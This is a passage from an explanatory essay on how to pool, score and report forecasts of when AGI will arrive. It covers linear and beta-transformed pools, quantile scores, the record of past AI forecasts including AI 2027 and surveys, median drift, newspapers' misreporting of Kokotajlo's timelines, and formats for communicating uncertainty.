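Halstead's cuts, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, fit this form. A reserve of 20% produces them if the fallback curve gives a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Other combinations would produce the same cuts, but writing one down lets critics see what the forecaster expects if the models are wrong.

The reserve has its largest effect on the tails. Suppose the models give only a 2% chance that the event comes after 2045, and the fallback curve gives 45%. With a 20% reserve, the combined forecast gives nearly 11%, and most of that comes from the possibility that the models are wrong.

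A reserve can make a forecast earlier or later. In January 2026 Lifland's median for an automated coder was a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AI better than top experts at nearly everything was a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the final stage too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. No formula gives the right size for r, but the revisions of 15 and 18 months show how far a month of criticism can move a carefully built model.

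### Repairs that learn from past forecasts

With enough past forecasts and outcomes, an analyst can measure how far a pool is from calibrated and correct it. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proposed the beta-transformed linear pool, and tried it on forecasts of rain. It first averages the experts' probabilities as usual, then passes the average through a curve B:

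F(t) = B(w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)).

B is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution with two adjustable parameters, α and β. If both equal 1, the pool does not change. If both equal 2, then B(x) = 3x² − 2x³, so 20% becomes about 10%, 50% stays at 50%, and 80% becomes about 90%. Setting both to 2 would narrow the linear pool's 80% interval for the three experts of 2023 from 2–76 years to 4–44 years. Values below 1 widen the pool, and unequal values shift it earlier or later.

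Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that, whatever the members' curves, some choice of parameters gives the pool's PIT values the variance of a calibrated forecast. The ordinary linear pool cannot always achieve this. PIT values with the right variance can still be unevenly spread, so matching the variance does not guarantee full calibration. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) fits the parameters by minimizing the average CRPS over a training period of past weather forecasts. The ordinary linear pool did better on Norwegian frost, where Cunen and colleagues had only nineteen past years to learn from.

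*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) proposes trimming the most extreme forecasts. This is a simpler fix, but the analyst still has to decide how many to remove. On a panel about AGI, trimming would also remove any minority that expects it within a few years, and nobody yet knows whether that minority is careless or well informed.

Extremising moves a pooled probability p away from 50% by raising the odds to a power a:

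p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

The right power depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. For the two forecasters from earlier, whose separate evidence turned 70% into 84%, it is 2. If they had the same evidence, it would be 1 and the answer would stay at 70%. Using a = 2 on the three experts' linear pool lowers the chance within five years from 26% to 11%. That large change assumes the experts had separate evidence, even though they had read and debated one another.

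In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) ask what a decision maker can guarantee knowing only that each forecaster is calibrated, and assuming nothing about how the forecasts depend on one another. Their opening example is about rain over a period divided into thirds.

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's chance of rain | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
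| Expert 2's chance of rain | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Actual frequency of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Calibration alone determines the last row. Expert 2 says 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days. Expert 1 says 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on 1/3 of those days overall. The rain in the first third already accounts for that total, so the middle third must be dry. Someone who sees both forecasts can therefore work out exactly when it stays dry, but neither expert knows this, and averaging their forecasts hides it.

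Even when forecasters are calibrated, many patterns of outcomes would usually fit the same forecasts. Guo and colleagues look for the decision rule with the best result under the worst of those patterns. They prove that linear programming, a standard method, can find this rule, and that with perfectly calibrated forecasters it guarantees at least as much as the best single expert. The rule can never do better than someone who knows how the experts' information is related. In one of their examples, that person earns 1.67 a day on average and the rule guarantees 1.64. Following the better expert alone also yields 1.64, so adding the second expert doesn't raise the guarantee in that case.

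The result covers yes-or-no events and requires knowing how often each combination of forecasts occurs, which we don't know for AGI timelines. Every other correction here has a similar problem, because α, β, the weights, the number of forecasts to trim and the power *a* must all be estimated from past forecasts and their outcomes. An analyst can borrow values from elsewhere. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses, found that aggregating and recalibrating forecasts was worthwhile in tournaments between AI forecasting systems. But those tournaments contain many questions that resolve soon, and a value of *a* that suits them may not suit a panel whose members share one model of computing power.

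### Scoring past forecasts

The simplest test of a forecasting method is to count how often its intervals contain the actual outcomes. About sixteen of twenty independent 80% intervals should do so, although a calibrated forecaster could easily see anything from thirteen to nineteen. Forecasters can also easily game this test by giving a very wide interval four times out of five and a very narrow one the fifth time. About 80% of their intervals will contain the outcome, but the forecasts will be useless.

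The quantile score prevents this because it takes account of distance. If a forecaster names date q as the quantile for probability p, and the event happens on date y, the score is

p × (y − q) if the event comes after q, and (1 − p) × (q − y) if it comes before.

Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives 2030 as the 10% quantile. If the event happens in 2037, the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. If it happens in 2029, the penalty is 0.9 for a single year, because an event should rarely come before the 10% quantile. For the p quantile, naming a date one year later raises the penalty by 1 − p if the event comes earlier and lowers it by p if the event comes later. The expected increase and decrease balance when the chance of an earlier event is p, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the quantile they actually believe.

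CRPS measures the accuracy of the whole forecast curve. It is twice the average quantile score over all probabilities, and also equals the area under the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative curve and a step from 0 to 1 at the true date. For a forecast of a single date with no uncertainty, it is the number of years between that date and the true date. The table compares two bell curves centred on the same date.

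| | Standard deviation of 1.5 years | Standard deviation of 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens on the central date | 0.35 years | 1.4 years |
| Event happens ten years later | 9.2 years | 6.9 years |

A narrow curve scores better than a wide one if the event happens near its center, but worse by a larger margin if the event happens far from it. Over many events, narrowing the curve therefore improves the score only as far as the forecaster's accuracy justifies. If an event may never happen, the analyst has to limit the comparison to the period before a closing date.

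### The record of AI forecasts

Some short-range predictions about AI have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, at the end of 2025, its panel's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming tasks, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years early. But as a reader pointed out, the set had only fifteen problems. The best models had each solved one at the time of the survey, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

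The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. To grow from 1.5 hours to the expert median by the end of the year, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, which is close to the average pace since 2019 but much slower than the pace since 2024. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

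Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's survey forecasts for 2025 with what happened. Many respondents were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 | close |
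| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | close |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% | too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% | too high |

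Every respondent shared some of the error on revenue because the survey gave the companies' starting revenue as $4.7 billion, a figure based partly on August data. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even with the right starting point, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well in this survey as people who expected them later, so a good record on one-year questions does not show whose timeline to trust. Epoch AI notes that two forecasters can agree about benchmarks and still have timelines decades apart, because they disagree about how closely benchmark results track the ability to replace human workers.

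*AI 2027* provides a different kind of record because it describes one course of events in detail. AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, so AI Futures Project averaged within categories first, which gives between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

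The errors again went both ways. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown on the team's chart, but that chart contained a mistake. The growth was 104% of the pace that the model actually implied for such a scenario.

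The rise to about 75% in the August 2026 update may overstate how much AI progress sped up, because Lifland and colleagues had dropped some old predictions from the comparison. These included the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, where SWE-bench Verified had been one of the worst misses.

Where *AI 2027* and the 2025 survey covered the same ground, they missed in the same direction. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on revenue, so pooling them would have kept these errors. The errors depended more on the subject than on the forecaster's general optimism, so the results don't show that the institute's panel was simply too cautious and *AI 2027* too bold, with the truth somewhere between. *AI 2027* and the survey were also connected, because AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, helped to write up the survey.

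Errors in opposite directions on different subjects are still mildly encouraging, because they are evidence against a single bias explaining all the errors. They do not show that the forecasts are calibrated, because most of these comparisons use only medians and so do not test whether the intervals are the right width.

Averaging errors across fields can hide a bias within one field. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk brought together 169 superforecasters and experts. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews 38 of its questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Those errors could cancel in an average over all the questions, but nothing would offset the AI error in a forecast of AGI.

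### Why fifty questions are not fifty tests

Suppose a forecaster gives medians for 50 AI benchmarks over the next year, and 45 of the results turn out higher. If the results were independent, this would be overwhelming evidence of bias, because a forecaster with correct medians would see a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, only about once in 240 million attempts.

But a surge in spending or a new training method would raise most of the scores together, and a stall would lower them together. With normal dependence and a correlation of 0.5, each result behaves like its own random draw minus a draw that all fifty share, as with the parallel conditions earlier. The number of results above their medians depends only on where the shared draw ranks among all 51 draws, so every number from 0 to 50 is equally likely. A forecaster whose medians are all correct would therefore see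 a split of 45 to 5 or worse 12 times out of 51, or 24% of the time.

The fifty results count as about two independent ones under the formula for the effective number. Among real benchmarks, Epoch AI reports that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite correlated with scores on the coding and security tests, perhaps because all of them reflect one underlying capability.

Questions from the same year share causes, so a good score on them is weak evidence of skill, and a bad score is weak evidence of its absence. A forecaster who did well on fifty questions in a year of fast progress may have done so because a single surge moved many of the answers in the direction they predicted. Adding more benchmarks from that year provides little new evidence. Questions from other years provide more, because each year brings partly new causes. So do questions that a surge in AI ability would not settle,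 such as those about public opinion or regulation. An analyst with only one year of data can average the scores within each group of related questions before comparing groups, as AI Futures Project did with its seven predictions about computing power.

### What moving medians show

A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later every year without any error. Suppose an event has a constant chance of about 6.7% of happening each year, which puts the median ten years away. In 2020 the median is 2030. If the event hasn't happened by 2030, the median is 2040, even though the forecaster still assumes the same yearly chance.

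By contrast, a forecaster's probability of arrival by a fixed date should not change in a predictable direction, because anyone who expects to raise it later should raise it now. In 2020 this forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2040. If the event has happened by 2030, the probability for 2040 rises to 100%, and if it has not, the probability falls to 50%. These two outcomes are equally likely, so their average is still 75%.

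AGI has not arrived whenever we check a forecast of it, so the probability of arrival by a given later date should fall a little. If the forecaster originally gave a probability *a* of arrival by today, a probability *P* of arrival by some later date should now be (*P* − *a*) / (1 − *a*), and the new median should be the old forecast's quantile at 50% plus half of *a*. Any further change means the forecaster has changed their mind.

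The rule is easy to apply to a forecaster who publishes such probabilities. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and the chance by the start of 2033 from 50% to about 45%. If the author had given a 1% chance that it would arrive in the first months of 2025, the passage of time would have lowered the 25% only to 24%, and news would account for nearly all of the change.

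Most of the longer records consist of medians. AI Futures Project has collected those of Kokotajlo and Lifland for AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

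If the event hasn't happened, the passage of time alone can only make a median later, so Lifland's move from 2060 to 2031 must reflect news or a change of method. One cause was that benchmark progress was faster than he had expected. He also thinks his move to 2035 in mid-2024 came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. The shrinking gap between the two columns is therefore weak evidence that two separate lines of reasoning led to similar dates.

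The passage of time can't explain most of the later moves either. Kokotajlo's median slipped by about three and a half years during 2025. If he had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving that year, its failure to arrive would have moved his median only to his old 52.5% quantile, probably a few months later. He and Lifland had changed their minds, and in 2026 they did so again in the other direction. That April, after new models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for AI that beats top experts about a year and a half earlier.

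The record looks less like steady postponement when we compare probabilities for a fixed date. Lifland's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was a little over 10% in 2021, about 20% in July 2022 and roughly 50% by mid-2024. It was higher in April 2025, then fell to slightly over 50% by January 2026. A prediction made in 2022 that he would keep raising his estimate would have held for nearly three years before failing.

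Forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus show the same large shift. The community median for a first general AI system was decades away in 2021 and in the early 2030s by 2023. The passage of time cannot have caused that shift, but people join and leave the platform, so part of any movement may come from a change in who is forecasting.

A forecaster who reacts too little to each piece of news tends to revise the forecast several times in the same direction. Kokotajlo's median moved nine times between 2018 and April 2026: earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier once. It changed direction only twice. If each move were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer changes would happen about one time in seven. This is a slight sign of slow updating, but several AI developments in a row can also justify moving a forecast the same way.

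## How to report a composite forecast

In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, had pushed back his forecast for superhuman AI by years. The forecast had moved later, but the newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in his 2025 forecast with a different statistic from the new one. Even a well-built forecast can mislead people if the forecaster doesn't publish the same few clearly labelled numbers each time.

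### A delay that was partly a change of statistic

AI Futures Project said in its correction that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old most likely year with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. The Post had also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. All four had mistaken the model's default display, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view, and some of the stories had implied that the group was once confident of 2027.

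The size of the delay depends heavily on which numbers one compares. The table uses Kokotajlo's forecasts for AGI.

| Comparison | 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year with most likely year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Old most likely year with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |

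The group accepted part of the blame. It had not reported its new most likely year or its old medians very prominently, so a journalist who wanted to compare the same statistic across the old and new forecasts would have had to search for the numbers. The website said whose inputs the default display used, but the group later switched the display to Kokotajlo's inputs because readers kept assuming the default ones were his.

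The confusion continued after the correction. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. According to the group's list, his median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. By October he and his colleagues had also twice moved their forecasts earlier, so the article was out of date as well as inaccurate.

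A month later the group moved its forecasts earlier again, and this time its own headline left out the uncertainty. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced that the intelligence explosion looked set to happen in 2027 after all. The text says only that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. The group gave chances of between 35% and 65% that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

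Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo's similar remark about 2027 and also omitted the condition, but it added that even most people in that community thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance should expect it not to happen two times in five, but readers can't know this from a headline with "will" in it.

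### The year in the title

Critics of *AI 2027* trace some of the confusion to its name. In an online discussion of Toby Ord's essay on timelines, one reader said it was a bit disingenuous to choose the most likely year. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's 2031 when the scenario came out, so the reader would have expected a story set in 2029 or 2030. He also worried that if 2027 passed without incident, the public would dismiss the authors and their warning.

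One author replied that the most likely year is a fair choice if it lies roughly between the 15% and 85% quantiles and the authors are open about it. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because the team thought giving one person the final say would work better than writing by committee. The author conceded that pushing for a date between the team members' views would probably have been reasonable. He had also given some weight to the value of telling people that drastic change could come very soon.

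Another participant defended the early date by comparing it to a project plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months but, when asked to write out the steps, produce a plan that takes four. The extra two months cover delays that the person expects but can't name. The four-month plan is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise, while the six-month estimate is better for scheduling other work. This supports writing a detailed scenario with an early date, but also keeping that date out of the title, where people will read it as the estimate.

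Members of the team get different results from their own test. In an early 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland thought that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance by the end of 2027, which puts that year inside the range. Lifland's own 20% quantile for an automated coder, an easier milestone, was also around the end of 2027, so for AGI that year was near the edge of the range for him, or outside it.

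The labelling was open but inconsistent. Astral Codex Ten's launch post explained that the authors' forecasts had moved later, but its summary introduced the events of 2027 with "we think" and no probability. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario in *AI 2027* their "best guess". They added a note near the top only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

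Lifland told AXRP that the name AI 2027 had made people focus on the date more than the team expected. He thought it had rightly led many readers to take early arrival more seriously, though some fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median. The team wrote two endings partly because it feared that a single one would look too confident, but the intelligence explosion happens on the same date in both. The choice of year was defensible, and a subtitle giving the authors' probability of arrival by the end of 2027 would have answered most of the criticism.

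### When the median path matches no possible future

Some forecasts describe a path over time, such as the growth of spending on AI or the speed of AI research, as well as a date. Forecasters usually summarise a set of simulated paths by taking the median in each year and joining the medians with a line. That line may not resemble any of the simulated paths.

Suppose spending on AI chips will triple for one year and then fall back, and the boom is equally likely to come in 2027, 2028 or 2029. In each of those years, spending is normal in two of the three possible futures, so a line through the yearly medians shows no boom, although one is certain. The yearly averages show spending at 1.67 times its normal level for three years, which doesn't happen in any of the futures either.

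Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues described this problem in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (2020). They imagined an island of a million people whose epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive, so their simulated epidemics differ only in starting date. When the epidemiologists summarise the simulations day by day, the islanders prepare for a peak of between 2,000 and 3,000 infections, but every simulated epidemic peaks above 4,000.

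The same thing happened in real forecasts. Juul and colleagues worked on Denmark's official projections of daily hospital admissions, which included 500 simulated paths from May to October 2020. In the worst case, which assumed that Danes would stop social distancing, 67% of the paths peaked above that day's 75% quantile. In the moderate and best cases, the figures were 54% and 38%. A hospital manager who took the upper edge of the shaded band as a cautious estimate of the peak would have had too few beds in more than half of the worst-case runs.

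The line through the medians may not be a possible future if the paths cross. If they never cross, the same path is in the middle on every date, and the line follows it. A simulation of AI abilities nearly meets this condition if the runs differ only in how soon the same growth begins. It doesn't if some runs start fast and then stall while others start slowly and speed up, or if the chart shows a rate that surges and falls back.

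One solution from Juul and colleagues is to rank whole paths by how central they are. The analyst draws 50 paths at random, marks the area they span, and gives a point to every path in the full set that stays inside it from start to finish. After 100 such draws, the paths with the most points are the most central, and the analyst shades the area spanned by the top half on the chart. An analyst who cares mostly about the near future can instead give a path points for each day it stays inside, with later days counting for less. Analysts can also rank the paths by a single feature, such as peak height.

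These choices affect the result, since the strict rule penalises paths with an unusual shape even if they are never extreme. Juul and colleagues say that researchers still need to compare the alternatives. The upper edge of the shaded area joins the highest points of different paths, so it may not be a possible path itself.

Their other solution needs no ranking. The forecaster names an outcome that matters and counts the paths in which it happens. In the Danish worst case, hospitals had less than a 50% chance of receiving at least 200 new patients on any day, and less than a 1% chance of receiving at least 400 a day for 40 days in a row. An AI forecaster could likewise report the chance that research speeds up tenfold within any twelve-month period, which a chart of yearly medians cannot show.

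### A consensus path

Sometimes an official or a writer does need a single representative path. Tomo, Tamano and Yoneoka (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean*, present a way to compute one from epidemic models that disagree. Their method first slides each curve earlier or later so that the waves line up, with shifts that average zero. It then looks for the curve u that minimises

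(1/J) × [d(u, u₁)^q + d(u, u₂)^q + … + d(u, u_J)^q],

where u₁ to u_J are the shifted curves and d measures the distance between two whole curves. Setting q to 2 gives a kind of mean, and setting it to 1 gives a kind of median, which a single extreme curve cannot drag arbitrarily far. The method considers only curves that obey two rules of the underlying models. The total population stays constant, and the number of infectious people rises as exposed people become infectious and falls as infectious people recover or die.

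Tomo and colleagues applied this to parameters from six studies from early in the pandemic. The resulting epidemics peaked from about day 50 to after day 500. The day-by-day mean and median curves were low and had several peaks, while the consensus curves had a single peak around day 130.

The choice of q still mattered. The median-type curve implied that each infected person would initially infect 3.25 others and stay infectious for 3.6 days, compared with 2.1 others and 7.1 days for the mean-type curve. One study's infectious period of 17.8 days probably raised the mean, so Tomo and colleagues suggest that the median-type curve may be more robust here.

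The consensus path shows what a typical epidemic looks like, but not how much the models disagree about timing, because the method removes most of that disagreement before combining the curves. A planner who saw only the peak at day 130 would not know that in one of the six models it came more than a year later. The method is suitable for presenting a single coherent scenario, as long as the forecaster publishes the range of dates beside it.

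### A calendar made of separate medians

A list of milestones with a median date for each has the same defect as a line through yearly medians. Lifland gave an example in his interview with AXRP, using forecasts that are now out of date. His median was 2032 for an automated coder, 2035 for AI better than top experts at virtually everything, and probably 2036 for superintelligence. Subtracting these dates overstates his median gaps between the milestones. His median gap was only about 1.25 years between the first two, rather than three, and two years between an automated coder and superintelligence, rather than four.

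This happens because the durations have long tails. Two of the earlier exponential stages, each with a median of two years, have a combined median of 4.8 years, so a calendar of median dates would show a gap of 2.8 years for the second stage. The gap is longer than that stage's median because the later date includes the risk of long delays in both stages.

This could lead to a serious planning mistake by a government that intends to act once AI has automated coding. Lifland's calendar suggests it would then have three years, but his own forecast gave an even chance of less than 15 months.

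A forecaster who has run a simulation can avoid the mistake by reporting the gaps as separate quantities, each with its own median and interval. To illustrate the forecast with dates, the forecaster can take them all from a single run, because each run is a possible future under the model. Three runs, in which AGI arrives at the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, would show readers an early, a middle and a late future. Since many runs reach AGI at about the same date, the forecaster should choose one whose other milestones are typical of that group. Choosing a run this way also avoids the problem with stories that follow the most likely event at each step.

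### What people take from a chart

Experiments on how people read uncertainty test the formats a forecaster has to choose between. They mostly concern buses, storms and statistics in the news, so they cannot show how readers would use an AI timeline.

A quantile dot plot replaces the smooth probability curve with a small number of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. With twenty dots, each represents 5%, and a passenger can work out the chance that a bus comes within ten minutes by counting dots. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) compared dot plots with density curves. People's probability estimates had about 1.15 times less variance with dot plots, a modest improvement, and people were more confident in their answers.

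Reading a forecast more accurately matters only if it leads to better choices. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* by rewarding people for deciding well when to catch a bus. With a quantile dotplot of fifty dots, people's choices earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than without any information about uncertainty (95% confidence interval 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent.

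Cumulative curves did nearly as well as the dots, which is encouraging for timelines because a cumulative curve is the forecast itself. Both did better than a written statement of the uncertainty. The usefulness of the written statement depended on which probability it gave, which is a reason not to publish only one interval. However, nobody will be able to practice with AGI the way commuters can learn from one bus to the next.

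Animation can help when the question involves several uncertain quantities. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, showed people an animated series of outcomes drawn at random from the distribution. Viewers judged two or three quantities together much more accurately from the animation than from error bars or from violin plots, which show the shape of each distribution. For most questions about a single quantity, the three formats did about equally well. Animation is therefore unlikely to make a forecast of one date clearer, but it could show how the order of two milestones varies from one outcome to the next.

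The US National Hurricane Center summarises a storm's possible paths as a cone, which widens as the forecast reaches further ahead because the position of the storm's centre becomes less certain. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, found that people can mistake the width of such a display for the size of the storm. People who instead saw a set of possible tracks understood the distribution better, but when they judged the danger at one place, they could give too much weight to a single track that crossed it. A forecaster who publishes a few simulated futures for AI should expect readers to treat a year that appears in one of them as a specific prediction.

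Admitting uncertainty may reduce the public's trust less than some forecasters fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Trust fell only slightly when people learned that a number was uncertain, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of figures. The experiments used statements about present facts, so the result may not carry over to forecasts, but it is still a reason to prefer "a 20% chance by 2030" to "possibly by 2030".

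### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts since 1996. Shaded bands spread out from the present, darkest in the middle, and the Bank draws them so that inflation should fall inside the whole fan about nine times in ten. After inflation rose far above its forecasts, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods.

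Bernanke's *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts. He judged that they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly, and attracted little public attention. He advised the Bank to publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast to help explain how it would respond if the economy developed differently.

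The Bank has since made more use of scenarios. In late 2024 it set out three cases for how persistent inflation might be. Its May 2025 report included one scenario with weaker demand and another with longer-lasting inflationary pressure.

The parts of a scenario fit together, whereas a fan gives a separate range for each date and so has the same weakness as the Danish bands. But a scenario without a probability is easily misread in the way *AI 2027* was. AI timelines have little besides the cumulative curve to show how wide the uncertainty is, so scenarios are better used to supplement the curve than to replace it.

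### One date or a broad range

Ord argues in his Forethought essay that nobody should sum up an AI timeline as a single number. If Kokotajlo had described his March 2026 forecast as "4 years", Ord thinks almost everyone would have understood something like three to five years, although Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from one year to more than twenty. Ord expects most people to treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, rather than as a median, as academics may hope. Once that year passes, people may also dismiss everyone associated with the forecast.

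Ord imagines a policymaker who talks through the distribution with Kokotajlo and concludes that the forecasters have no idea when it will happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. He admits that this understates the information in the curve, but considers it a much better summary than "4 years". In the online discussion of his essay, he suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

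Planners can fairly reply that they need a date. A ministry cannot write a budget for "next year or six presidential terms away". A very broad range is also hard to prove wrong. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, so almost any outcome this century would be consistent with it. He also expects some ministers to treat a broad range as permission to pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

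The reply shows that planners need a date, but not that the date should be the median. The right date depends on how much harm comes from being early or late, and the quantile score gives the rule for choosing it. If each year of preparing too late does as much harm as each year of preparing too early, the best planning date is the median. If being late does nine times as much harm, the best date is the 10% quantile. This would move the planning date from 2030 to 2027 on Kokotajlo's March curve and from 2038 to 2029 on Ord's.

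Other decisions need a probability instead of a date. Ord considers whether to start a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving first, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have, which he doesn't consider much of a loss. This calculation doesn't use the median of 2038. Similarly, thezvi rejects plans that assume more time than 2027 allows, as well as plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

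Ord is therefore right about how a headline number affects readers, but a range alone gives planners too little to work with. Reporting the probability that the event will happen by each of several years addresses both problems and lets readers work out a date that suits their decision. The median is still worth including with these probabilities, mainly for comparing forecasters and tracking one forecaster over time.

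### A model report

The table below reports a forecast made on 1 January 2027 by an invented panel of three people. They give chances of 5%, 10% and 15% that the event never happens. If it does happen, their median waiting times are 4, 10 and 20 years, each with a lognormal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm.

| Item | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Event | Five named judges agree that an AI system on public sale is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
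| Conditions | None: the forecasters allow for wars, pandemics, financial crises and government restrictions |
| Chance by the start of 2031 | 23% |
| Chance by the start of 2035 | 41% |
| Chance by the start of 2040 | 55% |
| Chance by the start of 2050 | 70% |
| Chance by the start of 2100 | 86% |
| Chance of arrival after that | 4% |
| Chance of never | 10% |
| 10% date | January 2029 |
| 50% date | October 2037 |
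| 90% date | None, because the curve levels off at 90% |
| Most likely year | 2029, with a 7% chance |
| Pooling rule | Linear pool with equal weights |
| Each forecaster's median, counting "never" | 2031, 2038 and about 2052 |
| Shared assumptions | All three start from METR's time horizons and expect computing power to grow at its present rate until 2030, so an error in either would move all three forecasts the same way |

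The most likely year and the median are more than eight years apart, and both describe this forecast accurately. If a newspaper took the most likely year, 2029, from this edition and the median from the next, it would report a delay of about eight years even if nobody on the panel had changed their mind. The panel can prevent this by listing the previous edition's figures beside the new ones and saying how much of any change comes from new evidence, a new method or a new member.

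A quantile dot plot can show the same forecast with twenty dots. Five dots fall before 2031, and three fall in each of the periods 2031–2035, 2036–2040, 2041–2050 and 2051–2100. One dot falls after 2100, and the last two go in a separate box labelled "never".
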